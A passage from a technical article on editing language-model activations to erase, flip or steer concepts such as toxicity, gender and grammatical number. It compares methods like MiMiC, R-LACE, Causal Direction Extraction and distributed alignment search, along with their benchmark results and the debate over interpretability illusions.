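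| Edit at strength 5 | Toxicity | Helpfulness | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.371 | 0.117 | 8.46 |
| Plain steering | 0.380 | 0.029 | 3.11 |
| LEACE-Switch | 0.346 | 0.116 | 8.47 |
| MidSteer | 0.281 | 0.117 | 8.48 |

The last column measures whether the model could still write about sarcasm, creativity, politeness and mathematics. Plain steering, which ignores correlations, badly damaged this ability without reducing toxicity.

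MidSteer reduced toxicity by about a quarter, but helpfulness never rose above 0.118 at any strength, so the edit weakened one concept without strengthening the other. Toxicity also didn't fall steadily as strength increased. It was 0.388 at strength 1, higher than without an edit, then 0.309 at strength 3 and 0.330 at strength 4. Differences of about 0.02 are therefore probably noise. In Qwen2.5-14B, MidSteer had no advantage. Its lowest toxicity was 0.245, compared with 0.265 without an edit, 0.244 with LEACE-Switch and 0.239 with plain steering, though plain steering again reduced helpfulness. The evidence that a one-way edit makes text safer therefore comes from one model from 2023.

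### Moving one class to match the other

A smaller edit is possible if the experimenter knows which value of the property each text has. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) edit only the activations with the unwanted value. They argue that erasure is poorly suited to reducing toxicity, because a model that can't distinguish toxic from harmless text might produce more toxic text.

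Their first edit has to give both classes the same average while changing the activations as little as possible. The solution is to add the difference in means:

h′ = h + μ₂ − μ₁

Researchers had often steered models in this way, but without a proof that it was optimal in any sense.

In the example with the covariance matrix [[2, 1], [1, 1]], suppose that (3, 1) belongs to the class with the higher average. Adding the difference in means moves it to (2, 1), a distance of 1. LEACE-Switch moves it by 4 and an ordinary reflection by 6. LEACE-Switch has to infer the property from the activation, so it reverses the entire unexplained component, which is 2. The class averages are only 0.5 from neutral, so most of that component must be other variation.

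Erasure also needs a smaller edit when the label is known. *LEACE* includes a version that subtracts from each activation the difference between its class average and the overall average. If both classes are equally common, the flip above is again exactly twice this edit.

Translation and reflection also treat variation within a class differently. Suppose a singular subject has a number coordinate of 16, when the averages are 14 for singular subjects and 10 for plural ones. Translation gives 12, which is 2 above the plural average, and reflection around the midpoint gives 8, which is 2 below it. The better counterpart is 8 if the extra 2 meant that the subject was especially clearly singular, because 8 is especially clearly plural, but it is 12 if the extra 2 had nothing to do with grammatical number.

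The second edit from Singh and colleagues, MiMiC (minimally modified counterfactuals), also matches the spread of the target class. With a single coordinate, the formula is

h′ = μ₂ + (σ₂/σ₁)(h − μ₁)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two classes. If these are 2 for singular and 1 for plural subjects, 16 becomes 11. With many coordinates, a matrix takes the place of the ratio:

A = Σ₁^(−1/2) (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₂ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2)

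Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices of the two classes. If both classes are normally distributed, this edit is the optimal transport map between them, meaning that it turns one distribution into the other with the smallest possible average squared movement. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) points out that when the covariances are equal, the edit reduces to adding the difference in means.

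Even if men's and women's biographies have the same average activation, each group can still form its own clusters. Singh and colleagues also prove that matching the spread, as MiMiC does, reduces this clustering on average.

The disadvantage is that a person or classifier has to identify the concept's value before each edit. LEACE-Switch and MidSteer apply the same formula to every activation, so Gaintseva and colleagues can build them into the model's weights, and the edited model runs as fast as the original.

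### Turning edited activations back into text

We can't learn what an edited activation means from any of these formulas. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Converting Representational Counterfactuals to Natural Language*, turned edited activations back into text. They used an encoder to turn each short biography into a single activation, edited the gender, and had one network draft a text from the edited activation. A second network then compared the draft's activation with the edited one and revised the draft, repeating this for 20 rounds.

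The erased biographies often mixed pronouns. After LEACE, the biography of a female yoga teacher included "He has also struggled with chronic illness which has given her perspective". Three annotators judged the gender in a sample of the texts. For biographies of women, they read 44% of the erased versions as female, 40% as male and 16% as unclear. With MiMiC, 96% of the texts had the intended gender in both directions.

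This fits Canby and colleagues' suspicion that an erased activation may have no natural counterpart. Gender-neutral biographies exist, but the decoder rarely generated one and mostly chose each pronoun almost at random.

MiMiC changed more than pronouns. When it made male doctors female, "Dr." often became "Ms". Words such as "engineer", "developer" and "Ph.D." became rarer, while "husband" and "nurses" became more common. Female-to-male edits made "finalist" and "awards" more common. To allow for the decoder's mistakes, Avitan and colleagues compared these texts with biographies that they had encoded and decoded without an edit. The remaining changes probably reflect correlations in the data, such as one between gender and engineering. An edit that matches the averages can't avoid these correlations. MiMiC+, a version that pushes activations further along the difference in means, added more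 stereotypes.

Individual examples are harder to interpret because the decoder makes many errors of its own. In one case, an edit meant to change only gender also changed a woman's year of birth from 1995 to 1999. Mistral-7B, a language model, had an average perplexity of 21 on the original biographies, 47 on those decoded without an edit and 52 on those edited with MiMiC, so most of the loss in quality came from decoding.

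*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) avoids the decoder. It separates the random choices in text generation from the model's computations, so an edited model can regenerate a text with the same random choices. Any difference must then come from the edit. This method revealed side effects, including gender edits that changed unrelated completions.

Flipped biographies can reduce bias. Avitan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions and measured the gap between men and women in how often it predicted the right one. Adding biographies edited with MiMiC to the training data reduced the average gap from 15.4 to 11.0 percentage points, while adding those edited with LEACE reduced it to 13.7.

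Erasing gender directly from a classifier's input can have a larger effect. In a similar test with BERT activations, LEACE reduced the gap from 19.8 to 8.4 points and lowered accuracy by 2 points. But when the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased activations, the gap rose to 15.8 points. LEACE makes the average activations for men and women equal across all biographies, but they can still differ within a profession, and the refitted classifier may have used those differences.

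## Gender in GPT-2 and GPT-J: finding the direction the model uses

A language model needs gender to choose between "he" and "she", whereas a classifier can predict professions without it. Fabien Roger, a researcher at the AI auditing organisation SaferAI, looked for the direction that encodes gender in the activations of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. In GPT-2, the direction that best distinguished men from women had almost no effect on what the model wrote. Both models are old, but recent work on other properties has found the same mismatch and helps to explain it.

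### A readable direction with little effect

Roger trained a linear classifier to tell sentences about men from sentences about women, using activations from the middle of the largest GPT-2. He then projected out the direction the classifier had learned. A new classifier still got 90% right, down from 95%, and the model's text hardly changed. With the same random seed, some completions began with the same words as before.

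He also tried R-LACE, which trains a projection to make a probe fail. Removing the single direction it found lowered accuracy to about 50%, and GPT-2 sometimes wrote "she" where "he" was more appropriate. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.6.

Roger found the same contrast for left-wing and right-wing politics, and for gender in GPT-Neo-125M. Roger tested GPT-Neo because it was probably trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might lead GPT-2 to keep spare copies of information. However, R-LACE's direction in GPT-Neo damaged the model's text on every topic, so a large effect does not necessarily mean that a direction is specific to gender.

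Ravfogel and colleagues designed INLP to repeat its projections because one is often not enough. Even so, Ravfogel replied to Roger that the contrast between the two methods had also surprised the team, because R-LACE had begun as an attempt to prove that INLP was optimal. For some goals, such as explaining the variance of the data, the most informative direction is also the one whose removal does the most damage. This does not hold for classification, where a probe's direction can be sufficient for predicting gender without being necessary.

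Ravfogel also pointed out that INLP needs many directions even on the examples used to train it. Overfitting therefore can't be the whole explanation.

### Clean separation and large difference

Roger's first explanation was reversed because he had swapped the titles of two plots. In his corrected explanation, the classifier finds a direction along which the two groups separate cleanly, while R-LACE finds one along which they differ by a large amount. GPT-2's output depends much more on the R-LACE direction.

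Roger later found a satisfying explanation in the work of Haghighatkhah and colleagues. They consider a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups. If a gap exists, only the points at its edges determine the classifier's direction, so two datasets with the same outline give the same classifier even if most of their points lie in very different places. Projecting out this direction closes the gap at the edges, but most points in one group may still be far from those in the other. The difference in means takes every point into account, which helps to explain why one mean projection could replace many rounds of INLP.

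Even a probe that uses every point can behave as Roger's did. Suppose the averages for men and women differ by 9.6 on one coordinate and by 1.6 on another, with standard deviations of 3.4 and 1 within each group. If the groups are equally large and normally distributed, the best probe puts almost twice as much weight on the second coordinate and gets 95% right. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the difference in means. After projecting out the probe's direction, a new probe still gets 90% right, compared with 50% after projecting out the difference in means. Two noisy coordinates are therefore enough to reproduce all of Roger's figures, and gender need not be spread over many dimensions.

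The angle also predicts what each edit does to the model. Measured along the original difference in means, an edit of strength α along a direction at angle θ leaves this share of the difference between men and women:

1 − α cos²θ

| Edit | Along the probe's direction (cosine 0.6) | Along the difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| Erase (α = 1) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Reflect (α = 2) | 0.28 | −1 |

Reflecting along the probe's direction doesn't reverse the difference in means here, because the angle between the two is not smaller than 45 degrees. If later layers read gender along the difference in means, the model should still treat women as women after the flip, but less clearly.

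Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, give a further reason why probes choose such directions. They study probes that predict a number by least squares, with an optional penalty λ on large weights. Along each principal direction of the activations, which are the uncorrelated directions in which the data vary, a probe fitted to n examples has the weight

w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

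Without a penalty, a direction that barely varies can get a very large weight from a tiny covariance, even one due to chance. A strong penalty prevents this by keeping the denominator large. As λ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances, so for a binary property the probe's direction approaches the difference in means.

Emneby and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B on people's birth years. They copied the coordinate along the probe's direction from one person's activation to another's and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match. The probe without a penalty fitted the birth years best, but copying along its direction left an error of 13.7, the same as leaving the activation unchanged. A penalised probe reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 from a direction trained directly on the model's output. Roger reported that a penalty on the weights made no difference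 to INLP in GPT-2, perhaps because it was too weak to change the probe's direction enough.

The choice of direction matters more for some properties than for others. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness, adding the best probe's direction had 21 to 64% of the effect of adding the difference in means, but the two worked about equally well for sentiment.

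### Erasing and swapping gender in GPT-2

Roger's erasure moves the gender coordinate to its median, and his swap reflects it around the median. These correspond to α = 1 and α = 2, respectively, in the general formula, with the median as the neutral point.

He tried erasing and swapping gender on a prompt that insulted someone called Ezra. The unedited model used "he" in all three completions, the model with gender erased in two, and the model with gender swapped in none. Three completions per model prove very little. If erasing and swapping had the same effect, both uses of "he" would fall in the erased group by chance one time in five. Even the difference between the unedited and swapped models would occur by chance one time in twenty if swapping had no effect. All nine completions also came from a single prompt.

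A better comparison uses the probabilities of "he" and "she". Roger computed a score that is 1 if the model always strongly prefers the expected pronoun, 0 if it has no preference, and negative if it prefers the other one. He also tested the opposite of erasure by doubling the coordinate's distance from the median.

| Edit | Classifier's direction | R-LACE's direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.87 |
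| Erase | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Swap | 0.68 | −0.29 |
| Double | 0.90 | 0.83 |

As expected from the angle, only the swap along R-LACE's direction reversed the preference. Erasing along the same direction left most of the preference intact, even though a linear probe could no longer detect gender. The activations probably still contained other clues, such as the identity of a name, in a form that linear probes don't detect. The swap apparently had a stronger effect than these clues, much as Schiffman's reflection of names did.

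The swap moves activations twice as far as the erasure does. If the effect were proportional to distance, the swap would have lowered the score to 0.59, but the score fell to −0.29. An experimenter who used only erasure would therefore greatly underestimate how much control this direction gives over the pronoun.

These scores come from the sentences that Roger used to find the directions, so they may overstate how well the edits work. The edit along R-LACE's direction also had side effects, such as changing the continuation of a story about unicorns, although text unrelated to gender generally stayed close to the original for longer. Doubling the coordinate slightly weakened the preference when it should have strengthened it, and Roger suspected that this edit had broken too much else.

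### Causal Direction Extraction in GPT-J

In GPT-J, Roger searched for the direction by its effect on the output. His method, *Causal Direction Extraction* (CDE), starts from two sentences that should differ only in gender, such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". Let h_A and h_B be their activations at the same layer and position. For a unit direction d, the patched activation is

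h = h_B + (d · h_A − d · h_B) d

It takes the coordinate along d from the "her" sentence and everything else from the "his" sentence. If d carries all the gender information the model uses, the later layers should respond as if they had received the "her" sentence.

CDE uses gradient descent to find the direction for which this works best. Let p_A be the model's probabilities for every possible next token after the "her" sentence, and p_d its probabilities after the patch. The method minimises

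KL(p_A ‖ p_d) + KL(p_d ‖ p_A)

summed over all the sentence pairs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) is the sum of p log(p/q) over all tokens. It is large when p gives a token a high probability and q gives it a low one, so using both orders penalises tokens that the patch makes too unlikely as well as those it makes too likely. Comparing all the tokens also provides more information than comparing only "her" and "his".

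To score a direction, Roger looked at the log-probability of one telling word, such as "pink":

success = (patched − "his" sentence) / ("her" sentence − "his" sentence)

For example, if the word has a probability of 0.0001 after the "his" sentence and 0.01 after the "her" sentence, a patch that raises it to 0.001 scores 50%. He limited scores to between 0% and 100%.

The directions came from simple sentences of the form "She took" or "He took", where the model should continue with "her" or "his". Among the methods that don't train on the model's output, only R-LACE found a direction that also worked on harder sentences, such as the one about colours, and to some extent on French ones. CDE did slightly better than R-LACE on both. Using the difference between the output vectors for "she" and "he" as the direction worked on simple sentences in the last layer but failed in the middle layers,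 so before the last layers GPT-J must represent gender differently from the choice of pronoun.

The transfer to French is good evidence that the direction does more than exchange two English words. Roger later tried models from a suite ranging from 19 million to 13 billion parameters and found, to his surprise, that the transfer worked as well in small models as in larger ones.

Some of the harder sentences also test for stereotypes. In one pair, "Arden loves to dance" should lead to "she" and "Arden loves to fight" to "he", although neither sentence contains a gendered word and only the activity differs. A direction that scores well on such pairs also carries stereotypes. This makes it useful for finding out what GPT-J associates with gender, but poorly suited to changing only whether a person is a man or a woman.

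The success score can't be used to detect this, because a direction loses no points for carrying more than gender. Roger therefore tested the gender directions on unrelated sentences about politics and facts. At layer 7, erasing along R-LACE's direction disturbed them slightly more than erasing along CDE's. He later played down this difference because R-LACE's results varied from run to run. CDE was more consistent and took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while R-LACE took a few hours.

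Roger also trained CDE on sentences about politics, such as "A state which is Republican is said to be", with "red" or "blue" as the answer. The resulting direction worked much less well than the one for gender, and it also affected the gender sentences. He had only a third as many examples as for gender, so the weak result doesn't show that GPT-J lacks a direction for politics. The word pairs may also be the problem, since "Republican" and "Democrat" differ in more than their position on a left–right scale.

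Two further experiments later made Roger less enthusiastic about CDE. In the first, he created pairs by automatically swapping the pronouns and names in ordinary web text. CDE worked much worse on these pairs, while erasing the difference in means still worked reasonably well. In the second, erasing the gender direction did not consistently reduce bias as measured by standard benchmarks.

The first result suggests that CDE depends on clean pairs. If swapping a name changes the meaning of the rest of the sentence, the direction CDE finds has to account for those changes too. The difference in means averages over many texts, so such accidental differences tend to cancel out. It was also nearly as good as R-LACE on clean sentences, and it takes almost no compute.

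### What the difference in means guarantees

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, proved a theorem that helps to explain why this simple direction works so well. Suppose that a model reads gender with a linear predictor, β · h + b, but we don't know the weights β. We only have labelled activations, and our labels may not match the model's own idea of gender exactly. The theorem concerns every linear predictor that beats a constant, meaning that its expected loss on our labels is lower than that of the best constant guess. For any such predictor,

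β · Δμ > 0

where Δμ is the difference in means. Adding Δμ to an activation therefore always raises the predictor's score.

The proof is by contradiction. Let women have the label 1 and men the label 0, and suppose that β · Δμ is zero or negative.

1. The average score for women is then no higher than the average score for men.
2. Replace each score with the average for its group. With a convex loss, this can't increase the expected loss.
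3. Replace both group averages with the overall average. This moves the women's score up and the men's score down, or leaves them where they are, so it can't increase the loss either.
4. Every activation now has the same score, so the predictor has become a constant guess. The original predictor can't have been better than that, which contradicts the assumption.

Step 3 requires the loss to be monotonic, meaning that a higher score never increases the loss for women and a lower score never increases it for men. Almost all losses used to train classifiers satisfy this.

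Conversely, any weights with a positive inner product with Δμ can beat a constant, given the right scale and offset. So for any edit direction other than Δμ, some possible predictor responds in the wrong way. In the example above, Δμ is (9.6, 1.6) and the best probe points along (0.83, 1.6). A model could predict gender with the weights (1, −1), because their inner product with Δμ is 8. But their inner product with the probe's direction is −0.77, so adding that direction would shift this model's prediction toward male when we wanted to shift it toward female. Editing along Δμ is therefore the best choice in the worst case.

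The EleutherAI proof covers edits that add a vector, but a similar argument applies to flips. Reflecting every activation along Δμ changes the difference between the group means from Δμ to −Δμ. Any linear predictor that did better than a constant before the edit then scores men higher on average, by the same margin it previously scored women higher. LEACE-Switch has the same property because it also moves activations along Δμ.

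The theorem guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size, which can be arbitrarily small because a predictor with tiny weights may still beat a constant one. It also doesn't guarantee selectivity, so an edit along Δμ can change features correlated with gender.

It also assumes that the model reads the property linearly, which may be false even for gender. When Roger plotted GPT-J's activations for the test sentences, they formed several clusters instead of varying smoothly along the direction.

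The best choice in the worst case is not always the best choice for a particular model. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) restates the theorem and calls the difference in means "the theoretically optimal strategy" when the model's parameters are unknown. But in all three models, Sadeghi and Becker found directions for sentiment, between the probe and the difference in means, that had 27 to 56% more effect than the difference in means. This advantage disappeared in two of the models when the texts used to find the direction matched those used to test it, so part of it came from the mismatch.

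### Gender edits in newer work

Later studies confirm that a few directions can control gender, though they use different edits. *Beyond Components* (2025) edits directions inside the attention heads. It sets the coordinates along the gender-related directions to their average for the opposite gender, then amplifies them. This almost always turned "he" into "she" and the reverse, excluding prompts where the model had initially predicted some other word. The amplification makes the result harder to compare with a plain swap.

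*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tests erasure on Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text. It takes the difference between the average embeddings of female and male words and removes that direction from the image activations at layer 16. On 20 images for each of four occupations, removing the direction made the model answer "female" less often, and adding it made the model answer "female" more often. An equally large random change had neither effect. Erasing gender pushed the answers towards the default, "male", instead of making them neutral, much as a model without information about number may default to one verb form.

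Finding a gender direction does not require labelled sentences. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, weight prompts by the model's own output probabilities to extract the direction, then use projections along it to reduce gender bias.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, replace the direction with a neural network that can both erase and flip. An encoder turns an activation into a code that should contain nothing about gender. A decoder then reconstructs the activation from the code and a gender label. The training loss is

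reconstruction error + λ × dependence between code and gender

The code alone is the erased activation, and decoding it with the other label gives the flipped one. The method also removes information that linear methods leave behind. In BERT activations for biographies, it reduced the accuracy of gender classifiers to about 56% while keeping profession accuracy at 74%. The best earlier nonlinear method kept profession accuracy at 56 to 61% for the same level of erasure.

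The proof that the flip is exact assumes perfect training and that everything else about a person is independent of gender. Real biographies violate the second assumption because some professions have many more women than others. Correlated features are therefore still a problem for flipping, as they are for linear erasure.

In the largest practical test, reported in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks asked language models whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in signs of race or gender. When the prompts included realistic details such as a company's culture, interview rates for the groups differed by up to 12%, despite instructions to avoid bias. The models favoured women over men and Black candidates over White ones.

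The researchers then erased race and gender in Gemma and Mistral models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. At every layer, they computed the difference in means, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, and moved activations along the resulting direction to the midpoint between the groups. Dividing by the variance instead would have given the textbook probe for uncorrelated coordinates, so their direction is a compromise between that probe and the difference in means. The bias fell below 1% in most cases and below 2.5% in all.

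Using zero as the neutral point for the coordinates could leave Gemma-3 unable to give a valid answer. With the midpoint, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than 0.5% in Gemma-2 and Mistral and by 1 to 3.7% in Gemma-3.

Karvonen and Marks reduced bias much more consistently than Roger had on bias benchmarks, possibly because they edited every layer, so later layers were less able to rebuild the information. The tests may also measure different things. A hiring decision can depend directly on the candidate's gender, while a benchmark may test whether a model associates nurses with women. That association can survive in the activation for "nurse" after the gender direction is removed.

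## Learning a subspace by swapping between paired sentences

The difference in means is the safest direction to edit when we know nothing about how a model uses a property. If we can run the model, we can also train a direction on its output, as Roger did for gender. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind, distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS learns which part of an activation to swap between two inputs so that the output changes to match the swapped property.

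### How the search works

Take "The author near the senators" as the base sentence and "The authors near the senators" as the source. They differ only in the number of the subject. One training step goes as follows:

1. Run the model on both sentences and save their activations, h_b and h_s, at the same layer and position.
2. Rotate both activations with an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Replace the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate the result back.
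4. Let the later layers finish the base sentence with this activation. The right answer is now "are", so compute the loss for "are" and adjust R to reduce it.

The model's own weights stay fixed throughout. If D is the matrix that keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero, the edited activation is

h′ = R⁻¹(D R h_s + (I − D) R h_b)

With a single direction a, this becomes the patch that Roger used in GPT-J:

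h′ = h_b + (a · h_s − a · h_b) a

In the earlier two-dimensional example, "author" is (3, 4), "authors" is (−2, 5) and the first axis represents grammatical number. If the search starts with the direction (0.8, 0.6), the swap changes "author" to (0.28, 1.96), which is still slightly singular and has lost about half of its word coordinate. The model would still lean towards "is", so the loss is high and training turns the direction towards the number axis, where the swap gives (−2, 4).

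A reflection would have given (−3, 4). DAS takes the new value from a real sentence, so the experimenter doesn't need a neutral point. But every edit needs a partner sentence, and training requires the correct output.

The rotation matters because a property rarely has its own neuron. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes "and" for two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its hidden units are 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and it answers "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), changing the first input to 1 should make the answer true, but copying the first hidden unit from the source gives a sum of only 1.54. After a rotation by 20 degrees, the two coordinates are x₁ and x₂. Swapping the first coordinate makes the hidden units add up to 1.88, so the answer becomes true.

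The experimenter has to choose k, the size of the subspace, in advance. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version, Boundless DAS, which learns this size along with the rotation.

### Comparing seven directions on 29 grammatical contrasts

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compares DAS with other ways of choosing a direction. Its 29 tasks use pairs of grammatical sentences that differ in one binary property. The tasks include subject number, gender ("John walked because he"), negation and sentences with gaps. It tests nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

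Each method supplied one direction, which went into the same swap formula, so only the choice of direction differed. Besides DAS, the researchers tested a linear probe, the difference in means, linear discriminant analysis (the textbook direction Σ⁻¹Δμ), the direction of greatest variance (PCA), the line between two clusters found by k-means, and a random direction.

They measured the effect of a swap as a change in log odds:

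effect = log [ p(is)/p(are) before the swap × p(are)/p(is) after it ]

If the model gives "is" 90% and "are" 10% before the swap and the reverse afterwards, the effect is log 81, or 4.4. A swap that leaves the two equally likely scores 2.2, and one that changes nothing scores 0. For each layer, the researchers took the largest effect at any position in the sentence, then averaged these effects over layers.

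DAS is the only one of the seven methods that trains on the model's output, so it might succeed by forcing the output instead of finding the property. To test this, Arora and colleagues repeated each task with arbitrary answers. In the gender task, for example, the model had to output "dog" instead of "he" and "give" instead of "she". Any success on these arbitrary answers comes from the method's flexibility, so they subtracted that effect from the effect on the real task. They call the difference "selectivity", but it is labeled "adjusted effect" in the table because it doesn't measure damage to other properties.

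| Direction | Effect, 14M | Adjusted, 14M | Effect, 6.9B | Adjusted, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 3.94 | 1.84 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 1.16 | 1.38 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 1.04 | 1.24 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| k-means | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| PCA | 0.48 | 0.54 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Discriminant analysis | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

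DAS has by far the largest effect, but in the largest model it falls behind both the probe and the difference in means after the adjustment. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of this advantage comes from DAS's access to the output during training.

The other rows agree well with the earlier results on probes. The textbook direction is hardly better than a random one, even in a model with only 128 dimensions. The successful probes had a strong penalty on large weights, which moves a probe's direction towards the difference in means. In tuning tests on the 70M model, the effect was 1.72 without a penalty, 2.70 with the best penalty and 2.57 with a penalty ten times stronger than that. The best direction seems to lie between the unpenalised probe's direction and the difference in means, as Sadeghi and Becker found for sentiment.

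Swapping the whole activation is a useful comparison because it gives the later layers everything the source sentence would have given them at that position. In Pythia-14M, this had an average effect of 1.40, while DAS achieved 3.94 with a single direction. One task required the model to choose "ever" after "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has" and "never" if the sentence began with "The". The model got only 38% right. Swapping the whole activation had an effect of 0.10 on this task, while DAS had an effect of 5.50. The model could barely handle negation here, so DAS can't have found the mechanism it uses to do so.

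The results for subject number look much better. With a distracting noun between subject and verb, the effect in the same model was 3.47 for DAS, 3.15 for the probe, 2.85 for the difference in means and 3.28 for the whole activation. Four such different edits had similar effects, so the model probably uses this direction.

Arora and colleagues also used the swaps to trace how Pythia-1B predicts that "any" can follow "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed". The negation affects the prediction at "that" in early layers, at "has" in middle layers and at "landed" in late ones. Like subject number in BERT, negation is therefore not stored in a single place. Earlier in training, the information went directly from "No" to the end of the sentence, and the intermediate steps developed later.

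### Changing one attribute and keeping the others

None of these scores would fall if swapping the number of "author" also changed the word to "senator". *RAVEL* (2024) tests for this kind of side effect by changing one attribute of an entity and checking the others. For example, if an experimenter replaces Paris's country with Tokyo's, the model should say that Paris is in Japan but still say that its continent is Europe. In tests on Llama-2-7B, the best method was a version of DAS trained to change the chosen attribute while leaving the others unchanged.

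Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included part of this test in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They used the country, continent and language of cities. Half of the questions are about the swapped attribute, so the answer should change, and half are about another attribute, so it should stay the same. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the expected answer.

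The benchmark also contains a binary property, the carried digit in addition. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry and 30 + 47 doesn't, so replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should change the first answer from 42 to 32.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, late 2025) reports on two new entries, both extensions of DAS. One passes the rotated coordinates through tanh, a function that squeezes numbers into the range −1 to 1. The other also adds a small neural network during training. The table gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers.

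| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS with tanh | 84 | 70 | 72 | 53 |
| DAS with tanh and a network | 83 | 70 | 72 | – |
| DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 | 54 |
| Selected neurons | 68 | 53 | 58 | 47 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 64 | 50 | 55 | 38 |
| Selected PCA directions | 62 | 48 | 53 | 37 |
| Whole activation | 53 | 47 | 47 | 35 |

Swapping the whole activation scores about 50 on the city questions because it changes every attribute, including those that should stay the same. DAS is clearly better, but even in its best layer it gets only 64% right for countries. Adding tanh raises this to 79%. Country, continent and language are hard to separate, perhaps because they are strongly correlated.

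Nobody has found a convincing direction for the carry in addition. The best layer reaches 65% in Llama. In Gemma-2-2B, DAS reaches only 35%, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance. The models may add numbers without a carry variable, or they may store the carry in a form that a linear swap can't transfer.

DAS ranks first among the original methods, but it constructs its own features, while the methods below it in the table select from ready-made ones. The benchmark also omits probes and the difference in means, which both beat DAS in CausalGym after accounting for the control tasks. So the newer ranking doesn't show which direction is best for a binary property.

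### Waking up an inactive pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explained how a learned direction can change a model's behaviour without being part of how the model normally works. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units with the values

h = (x, 0, x)

and its output is 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃, which equals x. Only the third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but is *disconnected*, since its output weight is zero. The second is *dormant*, which means that it could affect the output but never changes.

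If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and the expected output of 5. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which has no component along the third unit, gives the same output. The activations differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5.

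The second swap works as well as the first, although neither of its units does anything in the unedited network. The disconnected unit supplies the difference between the inputs, and the dormant unit passes it on to the output. Training on the output therefore doesn't distinguish between the two solutions.

Transformers have many dimensions in which such combinations can occur. Each layer contains a feed-forward block, which expands the activation into a longer hidden vector and then compresses it again. In GPT-2 Small, the hidden vector has 3,072 numbers and the output has 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden vector are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues argue that most feed-forward blocks between where a model writes a property and where it reads it will contain a misleading direction.

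They tested this in GPT-2 Small on the names task that Schiffman also used, in which the model has to work out that John, whose name appears twice, is giving something to Mary. The binary property was whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. They used DAS to find one direction inside the feed-forward block of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and another in the full activation after that layer. The second column below shows how much the model's preference for the right name fell, measured in log odds. At 100% the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name.

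| Swapped part | Reduction in preference | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block: everything | −8% | 0.0% |
| Feed-forward block: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Full activation: everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Full activation: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

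In the feed-forward block, one direction nearly halves the preference, while swapping the whole block slightly strengthens it. Most of the effect also disappears without the disconnected part, which by itself can't affect the output. The direction in the full activation passes both tests. (No part of the full activation is strictly disconnected, so there the researchers removed the part that the three main attention heads for this task don't read.)

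Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Swapping along one direction in a feed-forward block could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but swapping the whole block had almost no effect. In the task with names, they found an effective direction even after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. They recommend searching in the full activation, which every signal at that position must pass through, and checking more than a direction's effect on the answer.

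### The reply

Some of the researchers behind DAS disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) first object to the test. In the small network, the third unit is the good direction, (0, 0, 1). The output depends only on how far an activation extends along (0, 2, 1), so most of the good direction is disconnected too. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the good direction is also an illusion.

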